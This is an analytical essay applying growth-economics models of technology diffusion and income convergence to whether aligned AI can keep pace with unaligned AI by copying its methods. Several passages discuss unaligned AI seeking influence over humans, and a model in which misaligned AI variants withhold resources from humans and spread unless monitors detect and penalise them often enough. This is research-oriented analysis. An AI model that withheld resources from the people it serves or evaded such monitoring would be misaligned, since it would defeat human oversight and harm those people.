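# Technology diffusion and catch-up growth: can copying stop a productivity gap from compounding?

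## The question: does copying stop a small growth gap from compounding?

Technology diffusion is the spread of methods from those who developed them to others. Economists study it mainly across countries, where it helps explain catch-up growth, the rapid growth of a poorer economy as it adopts techniques already used in richer ones. The same economics applies to artificial intelligence. Some AI systems may act for the people they serve and stay within the limits those people set (aligned AI), while others pursue different ends without such limits (unaligned AI). If staying within the limits slows the aligned systems a little every year, they might fall too far behind to catch up, or they might copy enough of what the unaligned systems invent to keep the gap tolerable.

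### Compounding without copying

Take two groups that start with equally good technology, meaning that each gets the same output from the same labour, machines and materials. One group, the leader, improves its technology by 3% a year. The other, the laggard, manages 2%. Call the difference the growth gap, δ, here one percentage point a year, and call the laggard's productivity divided by the leader's the technology ratio, B. If neither side ever learns anything from the other, then

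B(t) = exp(−δt) = exp(−0.01t).

The ratio starts at 1. It stands at 0.37 after 100 years and at 0.007 after 500.

Over the first century, the laggard's technology improves more than sevenfold while the leader's improves twentyfold. The ratio of the laggard's technology to the leader's falls by only about 1% a year, but the total decline depends on the growth gap δ multiplied by time. With a one-point gap, the ratio halves about every 69 years. With a gap of a tenth of a point, halving takes nearly 700 years, and with a ten-point gap, about seven.

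A constant percentage gap does not compound. A laggard that starts 20% behind and improves exactly as fast as the leader is still 20% behind five centuries later. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same point about the size of economies: if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output stays eight times as large.

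### Strategy-stealing and the alignment tax

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving things that people care about. Christiano took the mathematical basis for this hope from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's games, every player picks an action and the players divide a fixed total under rules that are the same for everyone. Suppose a coalition contains at least 99% of the players and knows how the rest will play. It can split into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing group, and have each one draw its actions independently from the same probabilities that the opponents use. By symmetry, each group expects as much as the opponents do, so the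 opponents can expect no more than 1% of the total.

The real world is not a symmetric game, so Christiano needed an assumption to apply the result to it. The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that yields similar influence. He wanted that influence to be flexible, so that people could decide later what to do with it. Despite the name, nobody has to steal anything. An aligned AI can follow the same plan for making money as an unaligned one, with the proceeds going to humans instead. Christiano did not think the assumption was strictly true, and he listed eleven ways it could fail, but he judged it close enough to act on.

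The proof requires symmetry, meaning that the same action brings the same return whoever takes it. An alignment tax breaks that symmetry. The tax is whatever an AI system loses in performance, cost or speed because its developers keep it aligned, and the Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment Tax* counts developer time and computing power as well as money. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the opposite extreme, alignment removes all of a system's performance, and only unaligned systems are useful. Most people who write about the tax expect something in between. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date, because an aligned system can lose to an unaligned one by doing the work less well, costing more or arriving later.

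Such a tax may or may not compound. If aligned AI always reaches each level of technology two years after unaligned AI does, and the frontier moves at 3% a year, B stays at 0.94 indefinitely. If instead each new generation of aligned AI takes thirteen months to build, an unaligned generation takes twelve, and every generation brings the same proportional improvement, the aligned side grows at about 2.8% a year against 3%. The ratio then halves every 300 years, with no floor. Given enough time, the extra month per generation leaves aligned AI much further behind than the fixed two-year lag does, even though it sounds like the milder handicap.

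*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) collects findings that base models, trained only to predict text, beat their aligned variants on reasoning benchmarks, and that models get worse at judging how likely they are to be right as developers tune them further. This is some evidence that a tax exists, but "aligned" there means fine-tuned into a helpful assistant, which is much narrower than keeping limits while a rival keeps none. The findings also concern only levels, since each compares two versions of one model at one moment. A growth tax would show up only if the gap widened from one generation to the next.

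*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a direct penalty on growth. AI variants in the model grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves some share to humans and a misaligned one leaves nothing, so the misaligned variant grows faster unless sanctions hold it back. If monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, misaligned variants spread from a small start whenever σq is less than the share that aligned variants give away. Suppose aligned variants give away 10%. If monitors catch one offender in five and remove 40% of its resources, the expected loss is 8% and the misaligned variants take over. If they remove 60%, the expected loss is 12% and the misaligned variants fail to spread.

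The model includes no technology that one variant could copy from another. Its variants differ in what they keep, and the only habit an aligned variant could copy from its rival is giving humans nothing. So copying doesn't solve the problem of a gap that arises this way. It can help only where the leader pulls ahead because of better methods.

### The advantages of backwardness

Economists have long argued that, in that case, the laggard can stop the gap from compounding by copying the leader. Learning what the leader found is usually cheaper than discovering it, because the leader also has to pay for the failures. The further behind the laggard falls, the more it has to learn, so copying adds more to its growth. Once it is far enough behind, copying fully offsets its slower growth, and from then on both sides grow at the leader's pace.

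Suppose the leader grows 3% a year and the laggard grows 2% by its own efforts. Copying adds half a point to the laggard's growth when it is 10% behind and a full point when it is 20% behind. The laggard then slips until B, the ratio of its productivity to the leader's, reaches 0.8, where both grow at 3%. The productivity gap remains, but it stops compounding. How far the laggard falls before this happens depends on the copying speed, c, which measures how strongly distance from the leader raises the laggard's growth. If copying is weak, B could settle at 0.1 instead of 0.8.

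Economists call this "the advantages of backwardness", a phrase they credit to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. A country that industrialises late can adopt techniques that earlier countries had to work out for themselves, and may therefore grow faster than they did at the same stage. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued against the view, which he traced to Marx, that advanced countries show less developed countries their own future. He granted that this was half true, since Germany did follow England's path in the later nineteenth century. But he argued that a backward country's development could differ fundamentally because it was backward, and that one of the differences was speed. The idea may be older than his work: *Veblen and the origin of the catching-up hypothesis* traces it to the American economist Thorstein Veblen. Gerschenkron's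 version became standard, and Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, thought that good courses in political economy rarely left his model off the reading list.

His proposition was more limited than the slogan. It covered "a number of important historical instances", and only countries where industrialisation had finally begun. A country that never starts to industrialise gains nothing from its backwardness. The historical record therefore shows that some laggards benefited from being behind, but not that every laggard will catch up.

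Forethought brought the argument to AI by asking whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others combined. It considers four objections and finds diffusion the most convincing. It cites Japan and China, which grew much faster than the United States for part of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. It tentatively concludes that a leading country could still pull away, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. That is fairly encouraging for laggards in general, but less so for aligned AI, which lacks the freedom Japan and China had to adopt nearly anything that worked.

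### Level, growth and share

Arguments about catch-up growth often confuse three gaps. The gap in technology level is how far B lies below 1 on a given date. The gap in growth rate is δ, the speed at which the leader would pull away if nobody copied. The gap in share of resources is the difference in how much of the land, chips, factories, energy and money each side owns.

Historically, poor countries have also tended to be technically behind, which is one reason the two conditions are easy to confuse. According to the lecture notes *Topic 12 Economics Backwardness*, Gerschenkron never defined backwardness exactly, but linked it to income per head, literacy, savings, infrastructure and the level of technology. Because several of these rise and fall together, researchers often use income alone as a proxy for them all.

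In Christiano's setting the two come apart. Unaligned AI may have the better technology and still own one ninety-ninth as much as everyone else. Aligned AI and the humans it serves would then be the laggard in technology and, by a very wide margin, the larger owner. ("Leader" and "laggard" always refer to technology here, never to wealth.) A large owner can stay large for a long time while its technology decays in relative terms. Assume, crudely, that each side's resources grow at the rate of its technology, with the one-point gap from before and no copying:

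| Years | Technology ratio, B | Share held by humans and aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 97% |
| 500 | 0.007 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.4% |

The two sides have equal resources after about 460 years, when the laggard's technology is roughly a hundredth as good as the leader's. If copying instead stops the technology ratio from falling below 0.8, the same assumption leaves humans and their AI with 98.75% of resources permanently, a loss of about a quarter of a percentage point.

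This assumption favors the laggard, though, because an owner with worse technology may also earn less on what it reinvests, and then even a fixed gap in level keeps reducing its share. Shares can also shift for reasons unrelated to technology. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI spends everything it has on gaining influence while humans spend a tenth of what they have, so an AI with 1% of the resources ends up with something like 10% of the influence. He counted this as a one-time advantage, which does not compound over time as a growth gap does.

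### The judgements to make, in order

Whether copying would protect aligned AI depends on five questions. Their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones pointless.

1. Write down the gap. Does the alignment tax lower the level of aligned AI's technology, its rate of improvement, or both, and by how many points a year? If the tax falls only on the level and the level has no effect on growth, nothing compounds and copying is merely a bonus.

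2. Estimate the copying speed. Countries, firms and AI developers all have track records of catching up or failing to. A speed means little until one sets it against δ: copying that easily offsets a gap of half a point a year may do little against a gap of ten.

3. Check what the constraints allow. A speed estimated from laggards who could copy whatever they liked is too high for one that must refuse some of the leader's methods. For a method that aligned AI may not use at all, the speed is zero, however openly the leader displays it.

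4. Correct for faster growth and for secrecy. The historical estimates come from a world in which frontier technology improved by a few per cent a year and know-how leaked out through people. One reader who commented on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay, argued that leaks and spying would fall off sharply once AI systems had replaced the human staff who know the secrets. If that is right, the past overstates how much a laggard will be able to see.

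5. Convert the technology gap into shares of resources. This takes a view on how much each side saves, what it can earn with the technology it has, and whether the contest stays peaceful. The last condition can cut in the laggard's favour, since a majority, as Christiano pointed out, has the further option of simply stopping a minority from doing something harmful.

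## Modelling the gap when the laggard can copy

Whether a productivity gap compounds depends on how much copying adds to the laggard's growth at each distance from the leader. Growth economists have modelled this relation with several similar equations, which give nearly the same growth for a laggard 10% or 20% behind. For a laggard far behind, some equations lead to productivity settling at a fixed fraction of the leader's, while in others that fraction falls towards zero.

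### Closing a fixed share of the distance

The standard model comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, a short paper about schooling. They began by observing that better educated American farmers adopted productive innovations earlier, and they attributed this to those farmers being better at telling promising ideas from unpromising ones. A farmer who understands little of the technical journals is prudent to wait until his more educated friends have tried an innovation.

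To model this, Nelson and Phelps separated two levels of technology. T is the level that would prevail if every new technique spread instantly, and A is the level in actual use. T grows at a constant rate and A trails behind it. In their simplest version, A trails by a fixed number of years, and education shortens the lag. This is like the milder kind of alignment tax, in which aligned AI always arrives two years late. Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with this version because they thought the lag should depend on how profitable the unused techniques are, and that extra schooling should not shorten it overnight.

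Their second version became the standard one:

dA/dt = c(T − A).

Each year, technology in practice, A, closes a fixed share, c, of its distance to the frontier, T. Its growth rate is therefore c(T/A − 1), which rises as A falls further behind. If A grows faster than T, the gap narrows and A's growth slows until the two rates match. The gap, measured as (T − A)/A, then stays at the frontier's growth rate divided by c. If the frontier grows at 3% a year and c is 4%, the gap is 0.75, so A is 57% of T. Education changes c, and therefore how far behind A ends up, but it doesn't affect the long-run growth rate.

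Practice in this version improves only by drawing on the frontier. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, put the leading country's productivity in place of T and gave the laggard some innovation of its own:

laggard's growth = g + c(1/B − 1).

Here g is what the laggard manages without copying and B, as before, is its productivity divided by the leader's. The leader has nobody to copy and grows at its own rate, which exceeds g by the growth gap δ. Subtract the leader's growth from the laggard's, and the growth rate of B is c(1/B − 1) − δ. Multiplying through by B gives

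dB/dt = c − (c + δ)B.

The right-hand side is zero when B = c/(c + δ). Below that value B rises and above it B falls, so B ends there wherever it started. The distance left to go shrinks at the rate c + δ:

B(t) = B∗ + (B(0) − B∗) · exp(−(c + δ)t), with B∗ = c/(c + δ).

With the one-point growth gap and a copying speed of 4%, B's productivity settles at 0.80 of the leader's, covering half the remaining distance about every 14 years. If the two sides start level, the ratio is 0.90 after 14 years, 0.85 after 28 and 0.801 after a century. Without copying, it would be 0.37 after a century. At 3% growth, a laggard at 0.80 is as productive as the leader was about seven and a half years earlier, and that lag stays constant.

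As long as c is above zero, a growth gap in this model always becomes a constant level gap, and B never goes to zero, whatever the size of δ. A ten-point growth gap with the same copying speed leaves the laggard permanently at 0.29.

### What goes into the copying speed

A laggard's ability to take in what others have worked out, which economists call its absorptive capacity, sets c in these models. Benhabib and Spiegel make both c and g rise with the laggard's human capital, which they measure by average years of schooling, and note that c may also depend on institutional barriers. A laggard short of skills therefore copies less and also invents less, which widens δ. If δ rises from 1 point to 1.5 while c falls from 4% to 2%, the long-run ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.57.

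Access to foreign ideas also belongs in c. In *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, Buera and Oberfield (2020) model producers who get new ideas by combining something original with an insight from someone they happen to meet. In one version they meet the firms that sell into their country, so producers in a country with closed borders can learn only from each other. Better insights lead to better ideas, but with diminishing returns. At a middling setting of the model, learning from a producer a hundred times as productive leads to ideas only ten times as good. The model accounts for over a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan between 1962 and 2000.

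The idea also applies outside schooling and trade. For an AI developer, c would reflect its researchers and computing power, how much of the leader's work it can see, and which of the leader's methods it is willing to use.

The figure of 0.80 also assumes that all of the laggard's human capital serves invention and copying at once, as it does in Benhabib and Spiegel's main model. They sketch what happens if the same people must choose between the two. Copying then adds more growth than inventing whenever c(1/B − 1) exceeds g, and since neither return diminishes as more people do it, the laggard puts everyone on whichever adds more. With g at 2% and c at 4%, the switch comes at B = 0.67. A laggard that starts level with a leader growing at 3% would only invent for about 40 years, until its productivity fell to 0.67 of the leader's, and then only copy. It would keep falling behind until the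 ratio reached 0.57, as in the original Nelson-Phelps model, because at that point copying alone yields 3% growth. Anyone applying the formula c/(c + δ) therefore has to ask whether the laggard's own research would continue at full strength while it copies.

### When the help from copying has a ceiling

The other common form goes by the name of the logistic. It differs by one factor:

laggard's growth = g + c(1 − B).

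The copying term in the first model is 1/B times as large as this one. Near the leader, 1/B is close to 1 and the difference hardly matters. Further away it takes over. With c at 4%, copying adds this many points to the laggard's annual growth:

| Technology ratio, B | Nelson-Phelps | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 396 | 3.96 |

In the logistic column, the help from copying still grows with distance, but it levels off just below 4 points, the value of c. Even if the laggard is a thousand times less productive than the leader, copying will never add more than that.

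The long run follows from the same steps as before. The growth rate of B is now c(1 − B) − δ. It is zero at

B = 1 − δ/c,

which is a positive number only if c is larger than δ. If c is smaller, even the most that copying can add falls short of the growth gap, and B goes to zero. The path is easiest to follow through the inverse ratio U = 1/B, the number of times more productive the leader is, because dU/dt = c − (c − δ)U. When c exceeds δ, U approaches a finite value. When δ exceeds c, the second term changes sign and U grows without end.

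With c at 4% and δ at one point, the logistic laggard settles at 0.75, not much worse than the 0.80 of the first model. At a copying speed of 0.8%, the first model leaves the laggard at 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. In the logistic model it diverges, and after a long time B shrinks by 0.2% a year, the difference between δ and c. If both sides start level, the slow-copying case runs like this:

| Years | No copying | Nelson-Phelps, c = 0.8% | Logistic, c = 0.8% |
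|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

With slow copying, the logistic laggard's relative productivity after 500 years is fifteen times what it would have been with no copying. The gap still compounds, but the rate eventually falls from one percentage point a year to a fifth of a point.

How much the choice of model matters therefore depends on the ratio of c to δ. At a ratio of ten, the first model gives a long-run position of 0.91 and the logistic gives 0.90, so the choice hardly matters. The two figures are 0.80 and 0.75 at a ratio of four, 0.67 and 0.50 at two, and 0.52 and 0.09 at 1.1. In that last case, if δ is one percentage point, U in the logistic model takes about 700 years to cover half its remaining distance, so in practice the laggard looks as if it is falling behind for good.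 Below a ratio of one, only the first model still gives a floor.

Benhabib and Spiegel give two reasons why copying should have a ceiling. The first is that techniques from a very distant leader may not suit the laggard, whose mix of labour, skills and machines is different. The second comes from epidemiology. A method that spreads by contact between users and non-users spreads slowly while there are few users to learn from, fastest when half the population has it, and slowly again when few are left to convert. Benhabib and Spiegel describe catch-up as fastest at intermediate distances. That is true of the absolute gain in productivity, which peaks when the laggard is at half the leader's level, but the growth rate keeps rising with distance, by less and less.

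They also show that the two models are ends of one family. With a parameter s, the growth rate of B becomes

(c/s)(1 − B^s) − δ.

Setting s = 1 gives the logistic and s = −1 gives Nelson-Phelps. As s approaches 0, the copying term becomes c times the logarithm of 1/B (Gompertz growth), which has no ceiling but rises very slowly as B falls. For any s above zero the ceiling is c/s, and if δ is larger the laggard keeps falling further behind. With the slow copying speed of 0.8%, the long-run ratio is 0.44 at s = −1, 0.29 at s = 0, 0.14 at s = 0.5 and zero at s = 1. A careful study would therefore estimate s as well as c. When Benhabib and Spiegel did so for a cross-section of countries, their results favoured the logistic.

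If inventing and copying are both proportional to schooling, the condition that c exceed δ becomes a minimum level of schooling. Here c and g stand for what one year of schooling adds to copying and to inventing. The laggard can match the leader's growth only if the leader has less than 1 + c/g times the laggard's schooling. If a year of schooling adds twice as much to copying as to inventing, a laggard with more than a third of the leader's schooling settles at a fixed ratio to the leader's productivity, and one with less falls further and further behind. This threshold rises with the leader's schooling.

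### A model in which every laggard keeps up

A recent framework reaches the optimistic conclusion from firms' own decisions. In Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), *Technology and Economic Development*, a country's technology, Q, is the range of intermediate inputs its firms know how to make, and output equals Q. The world frontier has a wider range, which grows at the rate g_W whatever the country does. The ratio of the two, q, plays the part of B. Firms pay to add inputs to their range, mostly by adapting what exists at the frontier, and the further behind the country is, the more they get for their money. One unit of spending brings in θq^(−ε)/Γ new inputs. Here θ is absorptive capacity, Γ is the cost of the effort, and ε, a positive number, measures how strongly distance helps. If x is the share of output that goes into this effort, then

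growth rate of q = (θ/Γ) · q^(−ε) · x − g_W.

The long-run position comes from comparing what another input costs with what it earns. Each one yields a profit π a year, and the firm keeps it with probability β, since it may lose it to expropriation or corruption. If the country grows at the frontier's rate, investors discount that income at ρ + g_W, where ρ is their impatience. An input is then worth βπ/(ρ + g_W). It costs Γq^ε/θ. Setting the two equal gives

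q∗ = [θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g_W))]^(1/ε).

Better schools or safer property rights raise a country's position without changing its long-run growth rate, which is g_W for every country. With the values that Acemoglu and colleagues use to draw the dynamics (a frontier growing at 1.5%, ε at 1.1), q∗ is about 0.55. Halving the absorptive capacity lowers it to 0.29, but a country at either position grows at 1.5%. A country that starts below its q∗, or that improves its schools or courts, grows faster than the frontier for a while, but the extra growth fades as it nears its new position.

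If an alignment tax, the extra cost of keeping a system aligned, doubled the cost of every improvement, Γ would double and q∗ would fall from 0.55 to 0.29, as it does when absorptive capacity halves. The tax would lower the laggard's level without making the gap compound, because the laggard in this model has no growth rate of its own. All its progress comes from a process that costs less the further behind it falls.

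When ε is small, distance from the leader helps the laggard only a little. The exponent 1/ε is then large, and the laggard can settle far below the leader. With the other values unchanged, setting ε at 0.2 lowers the laggard's long-run productivity from 0.55 of the leader's to 0.04, and halving absorptive capacity lowers it further to about 0.001. The gap still settles at a fixed size, as the theorem requires, but it can be very large.

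The laggard keeps pace in this model because its advantage, q^(−ε), rises without limit as q approaches zero, so the cost of another input falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a country growing permanently more slowly than the frontier would end up infinitely far behind, which would make "additional innovations infinitely cheap", so it could not go on growing more slowly. This conclusion holds if the advantage does rise without limit. If it were instead capped, so that a laggard, however backward, got at most 1.5 times as much for its spending as it would at the frontier, the country would fall behind, because with the same parameter values it needs a factor of about 1.9 to keep pace. It would grow by 0.95% a year in equilibrium, against the frontier's 1.5%, and its relative position would halve every 126 years. Its people would also invest less than before, because the return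 on adopting technology would be lower.

Acemoglu and colleagues end their discussion of inappropriate technology, meaning methods that do not suit the laggard's conditions, by remarking that if backwardness makes some frontier methods less suitable, that could offset the advantage of being behind. They also sketch an extension in which countries below a certain threshold become much worse at absorbing frontier ideas. Countries above the threshold behave as in the main model, while those below it may settle at a much lower level or keep falling behind, so the world splits into two groups. The baseline model leaves out both possibilities, so its conclusion is not evidence against them.

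### The price of copying, and who pays for the inventions

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1997) models the gap through the cost of copying. The leading country discovers new products and the follower copies them, which is cheaper than discovery over some range. Copying becomes more expensive as fewer uncopied products remain, presumably because the easy ones are copied first. A follower far behind the leader therefore grows fast, then slows as the gap narrows. This produces conditional convergence, in which each economy approaches its own long-run level, possibly well below the leader's.

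In all the forms, copying gets harder as the pool of uncopied products shrinks. They differ in how cheap copying becomes when the pool is full, as Benhabib and Spiegel's simplified version of the Barro and Sala-i-Martin model shows. Suppose the follower spends a constant amount per existing product, enough to grow at 2% a year if each copy cost a standard price, and the leader grows at 3%. In one variant, the price of a copy is the standard price times B, the follower's level relative to the leader's, so a follower at a tenth of the leader's level pays a tenth of the standard price. Its growth is 2% divided by B, which matches the leader's at B = 0.67. In the other variant, the price is the standard price divided by (1 − B), which also falls as the gap widens, but never below the standard price. Growth is then 2% times (1 − B), which is below 3% at any distance, so the follower falls behind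 permanently. A laggard at risk of this should therefore find out whether copying has a minimum cost that distance cannot reduce, such as the cost of understanding a method or rebuilding it on its own equipment. Most methods probably have one, but how high it is relative to the growth gap is an empirical question.

These models take the leader's growth as given. Benhabib and Spiegel ask at the start of their paper why anyone would invent, instead of waiting for someone else to do it, if invention costs money and others get the results for free. Growth theorists have answered by adding frictions. Barro and Sala-i-Martin assume that inventing costs less than copying in the leading country and more than copying in the follower, so each country does whichever is cheaper for it. In other models, patents protect inventors in rich countries while poorer countries pay something to copy, or imitators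 have to wait, so a lead is worth having while it lasts.

In the 1995 working-paper version, Barro and Sala-i-Martin conclude that where intellectual property rights are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. In *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (1994), all countries eventually grow at the same rate and rank by how quickly they adopt inventions. That common rate depends on research in every country, which in turn depends on what inventions earn at home and abroad. So c and the leader's growth rate are not independent, and very easy copying may slow the frontier while it raises the laggard's ratio. Copying would also reduce the advantage of an unaligned AI that wants influence and cares nothing for royalties, and the AI could respond by inventing less or hiding more.

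### Telling the forms apart

After 35 years, the slow-copying laggard in the second table is at 0.74 in one model and 0.73 in the other, a difference too small for any measure of productivity to detect. Benhabib and Spiegel's data also cover 35 years, from 1960 to 1995, and they could compare the forms only because many countries were already far behind in 1960. Near the leader, every model in the family reduces to the same expression, c(1 − B). An aligned AI that began level with its rivals would therefore learn its copying speed from the early record, but almost nothing about whether a ceiling was coming.

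The Nelson-Phelps and logistic forms differ when the laggard is far behind the leader. If a laggard's productivity falls from half the leader's to a quarter, with its abilities unchanged, copying's contribution to its growth triples under Nelson-Phelps but rises by half under the logistic. Taken at face value, extreme cases seem to rule out Nelson-Phelps. At a copying speed of 4%, copying should add 36 percentage points to the annual growth of a country with a tenth of the leader's productivity, and no national economy has sustained growth close to that rate.

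But the countries furthest behind also tend to have the worst schools and institutions, so their c is probably lower. A Nelson-Phelps laggard with c at 0.4% and B at 0.1 gains 3.6 points a year, the same as a logistic laggard with c at 4%. Unless researchers measure absorptive capacity separately from distance, they cannot tell a ceiling on copying from a shortage of skills. Including years of schooling, as Benhabib and Spiegel do, helps, but any unmeasured factor that holds a country back will still look like a ceiling.

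Evidence that diffusion slows with distance can also mislead here. Buera and Oberfield cite such a finding, but it concerns geographical distance. It shows that contact matters for c but has no bearing on how c works across a wide technological gap.

Laggards that settle far below the leader would be more informative. In the logistic model, a laggard settles at less than a tenth of the leader's level only if δ is between 90% and 100% of c, which is a narrow range. In the Nelson-Phelps model, any δ more than nine times c is enough. A sizeable group of economies that stayed at a few per cent of the leader's productivity for generations would therefore be evidence against the logistic model, while a group that kept falling further behind would be evidence for it.

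The cleanest test would follow one laggard as its leader pulls away, while the laggard's staff, equipment and access stay roughly the same. Suppose the leader goes from twice as productive as the laggard to four times. If copying then adds much less than three times as many percentage points to the laggard's growth as before, copying is becoming less effective as the gap widens. If the contribution has almost stopped rising, it is close to its ceiling, which can be compared directly with δ.

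## Estimating the speed of catch-up from the record of countries

The copying speeds of 4% and 0.8% used so far were only illustrations. Estimating a real speed requires data on laggards that stayed behind a leader for a long time. Countries provide the longest such record, with national accounts for most of the world since 1960 and for a few countries since 1870. Economists have used this record mainly to study whether poor countries catch up with rich ones, by estimating how fast their incomes converge. Copying is only one cause of that convergence.

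### What a convergence regression measures

The basic test relates each country's growth over some period to its income per person at the start:

average yearly growth = a + b · log(initial income).

If b is negative, poorer countries grew faster on average. If b is −0.7 percentage points, a country half as rich as another grew about half a point a year faster, and a country a tenth as rich grew 1.6 points faster. The slope slightly understates the speed of catch-up, because catch-up slows as the gap closes. If countries close a share λ of the logarithmic gap each year, then over T years b = −(1 − exp(−λT))/T. A slope of −0.76 points over ten years means a speed of 0.79% a year, which would close half the gap in 88 years, compared with about 35 years at 2% a year.

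When initial income is the only explanatory variable in the regression, economists call a negative b unconditional convergence. This means laggards are on average heading for the leaders' level, so a gap would eventually close. If b is near zero, gaps tend neither to shrink nor to grow, and if it is positive, they compound. When researchers add controls such as schooling, investment or the quality of government, a negative b shows only conditional convergence. A laggard with worse schools or government then stays behind, but at a roughly constant distance.

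Even unconditional convergence means only that poorer countries grow faster on average. The spread of incomes can still widen if wars, booms and crises push incomes apart faster than catch-up brings them together.

### Sixteen rich countries, then a hundred

William Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, compared sixteen industrialised countries between 1870 and 1979. Those with the lowest output per hour in 1870 grew fastest, and that starting level accounted for almost nine-tenths of the variation in growth.

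Bradford De Long (1988) replied that Baumol's choice of countries had all but guaranteed his finding of convergence. Historians had reconstructed long series for countries that were rich by the 1970s, and a country that was poor in 1870 could join that group only by growing fast. De Long instead chose countries that already looked prosperous in 1870, adding Argentina, Chile, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, among others, and dropping Japan. The relationship weakened, and modest errors in the 1870 figures were enough to explain the rest. If a historian sets 1870 income too low, growth since 1870 comes out too high, so errors alone can look like convergence. Judging copying among AI developers only by those still competing today would introduce the same selection bias as Baumol's sample.

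Larger samples removed the selection problem but showed much less convergence. Robert Barro's *Economic Growth in a Cross Section of Countries* (1991) covered 98 countries from 1960 to 1985. Initial income by itself hardly predicted growth, but among countries with similar school enrolment, the poorer ones grew faster. Mankiw, Romer and Weil's *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth* (1992) controlled for investment, population growth and schooling over the same period, and estimated convergence speeds from 1.4% a year in its widest sample to 2% among the rich countries of the OECD. Barro later called 2% an "iron law" of conditional convergence.

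The conditional result is compatible with enormous gaps. Lant Pritchett (1997) estimated in *Divergence, Big Time* that the ratio between the richest and the poorest countries' incomes grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990. This means that the richest countries' incomes grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster on average, even with whatever copying took place.

### Catch-up since the 1990s

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, repeated the unconditional test with 25 more years of data. They compared growth over successive ten-year windows, leaving out very small countries and those that depended almost entirely on natural resources. Incomes diverged at 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, but converged at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. The result held when they removed any one region, the growth miracles or the growth disasters. It depends more on the starting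 date, and Johnson and Papageorgiou (2020), who measured growth from 1960 onward, found no unconditional convergence.

Part of the change came from the leaders. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s and slowest after 2000, while the other three quarters sped up during the 1990s. Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, attribute the change mainly to faster growth in developing countries. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, points out that incomes can also converge when some countries' long-run paths shift down, so that they fall back towards others. This distinction matters for a laggard facing an unaligned AI. A leader that slows down for its own reasons narrows the growth gap δ, but a laggard can't count on an AI that seeks influence to slow down.

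Poor countries also became more like rich ones. Of the 20 measures of policy, institutions and human capital that Kremer and colleagues could compare over time, 17 converged between 1985 and 2015, mostly towards the values typical of rich countries. Measures that had predicted growth also came to predict it less well. A country that scored one standard deviation higher on political rights in 1985 tended to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade, but by 2005 that advantage had almost gone. Because the characteristics that held poor countries back became rarer and slowed growth less, unconditional convergence moved closer to conditional convergence, whose speed showed no clear trend.

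The latest evidence is thin and less encouraging. In the July 2026 teaching slides *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, the estimated speed of convergence among 84 countries with data since 1960 is only 0.36% a year between 2000 and 2019, a half-life of about 190 years. According to a press column reposted by Today in the Markets, World Bank data show almost no relation between income and growth from 2015 to 2022, and the poorer countries grew more slowly after 2019. Pandemic years make up nearly half of that window, so it may be a poor guide to the trend. But unconditional convergence lasted perhaps twenty years, after more than a century of divergence, which is a weak basis for expecting lagging countries in general to catch up.

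### Does each country have its own long-run level?

The convergence that Kremer and colleagues found may also be partly a product of their method. In a comment published with the paper, Acemoglu and Molina (2022) argue that these regressions leave out permanent differences between countries. Suppose one country has settled at an income of 100 and another at 20, both grow at 2%, and each returns quickly to its own path after a recession. A regression of growth on income without a separate constant for each country would have a slope of zero, so it would not detect the strong pull of each country towards its own path.

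Acemoglu and Molina added the constants, called country fixed effects, and let each country have its own speed. They found convergence in 88% of countries, with the median country closing about 4% of its distance each year. On the same data, the regression without fixed effects gave a speed of almost exactly zero. They also estimated a single speed for all countries in each decade, and with fixed effects it showed no trend. They attribute the change that Kremer and colleagues reported to a bias that varied over time.

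That 88% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data average only 46 yearly observations per country, and a series that wanders at random for that long will usually look as if it were returning to some average. Errors in yearly income figures have the same effect, as Kremer and colleagues noted. They defended their own approach by arguing that fixed effects absorb what they wanted to study, which is whether countries' long-run levels are drawing together. When they let the effects differ by decade, they found that the spread between them had shrunk since 1990. They had also claimed that the effects showed little stability, but withdrew this after Acemoglu and Molina found correlations above 95% between decades. Both findings can be true, since countries may keep their ranking while the distances between them shrink.

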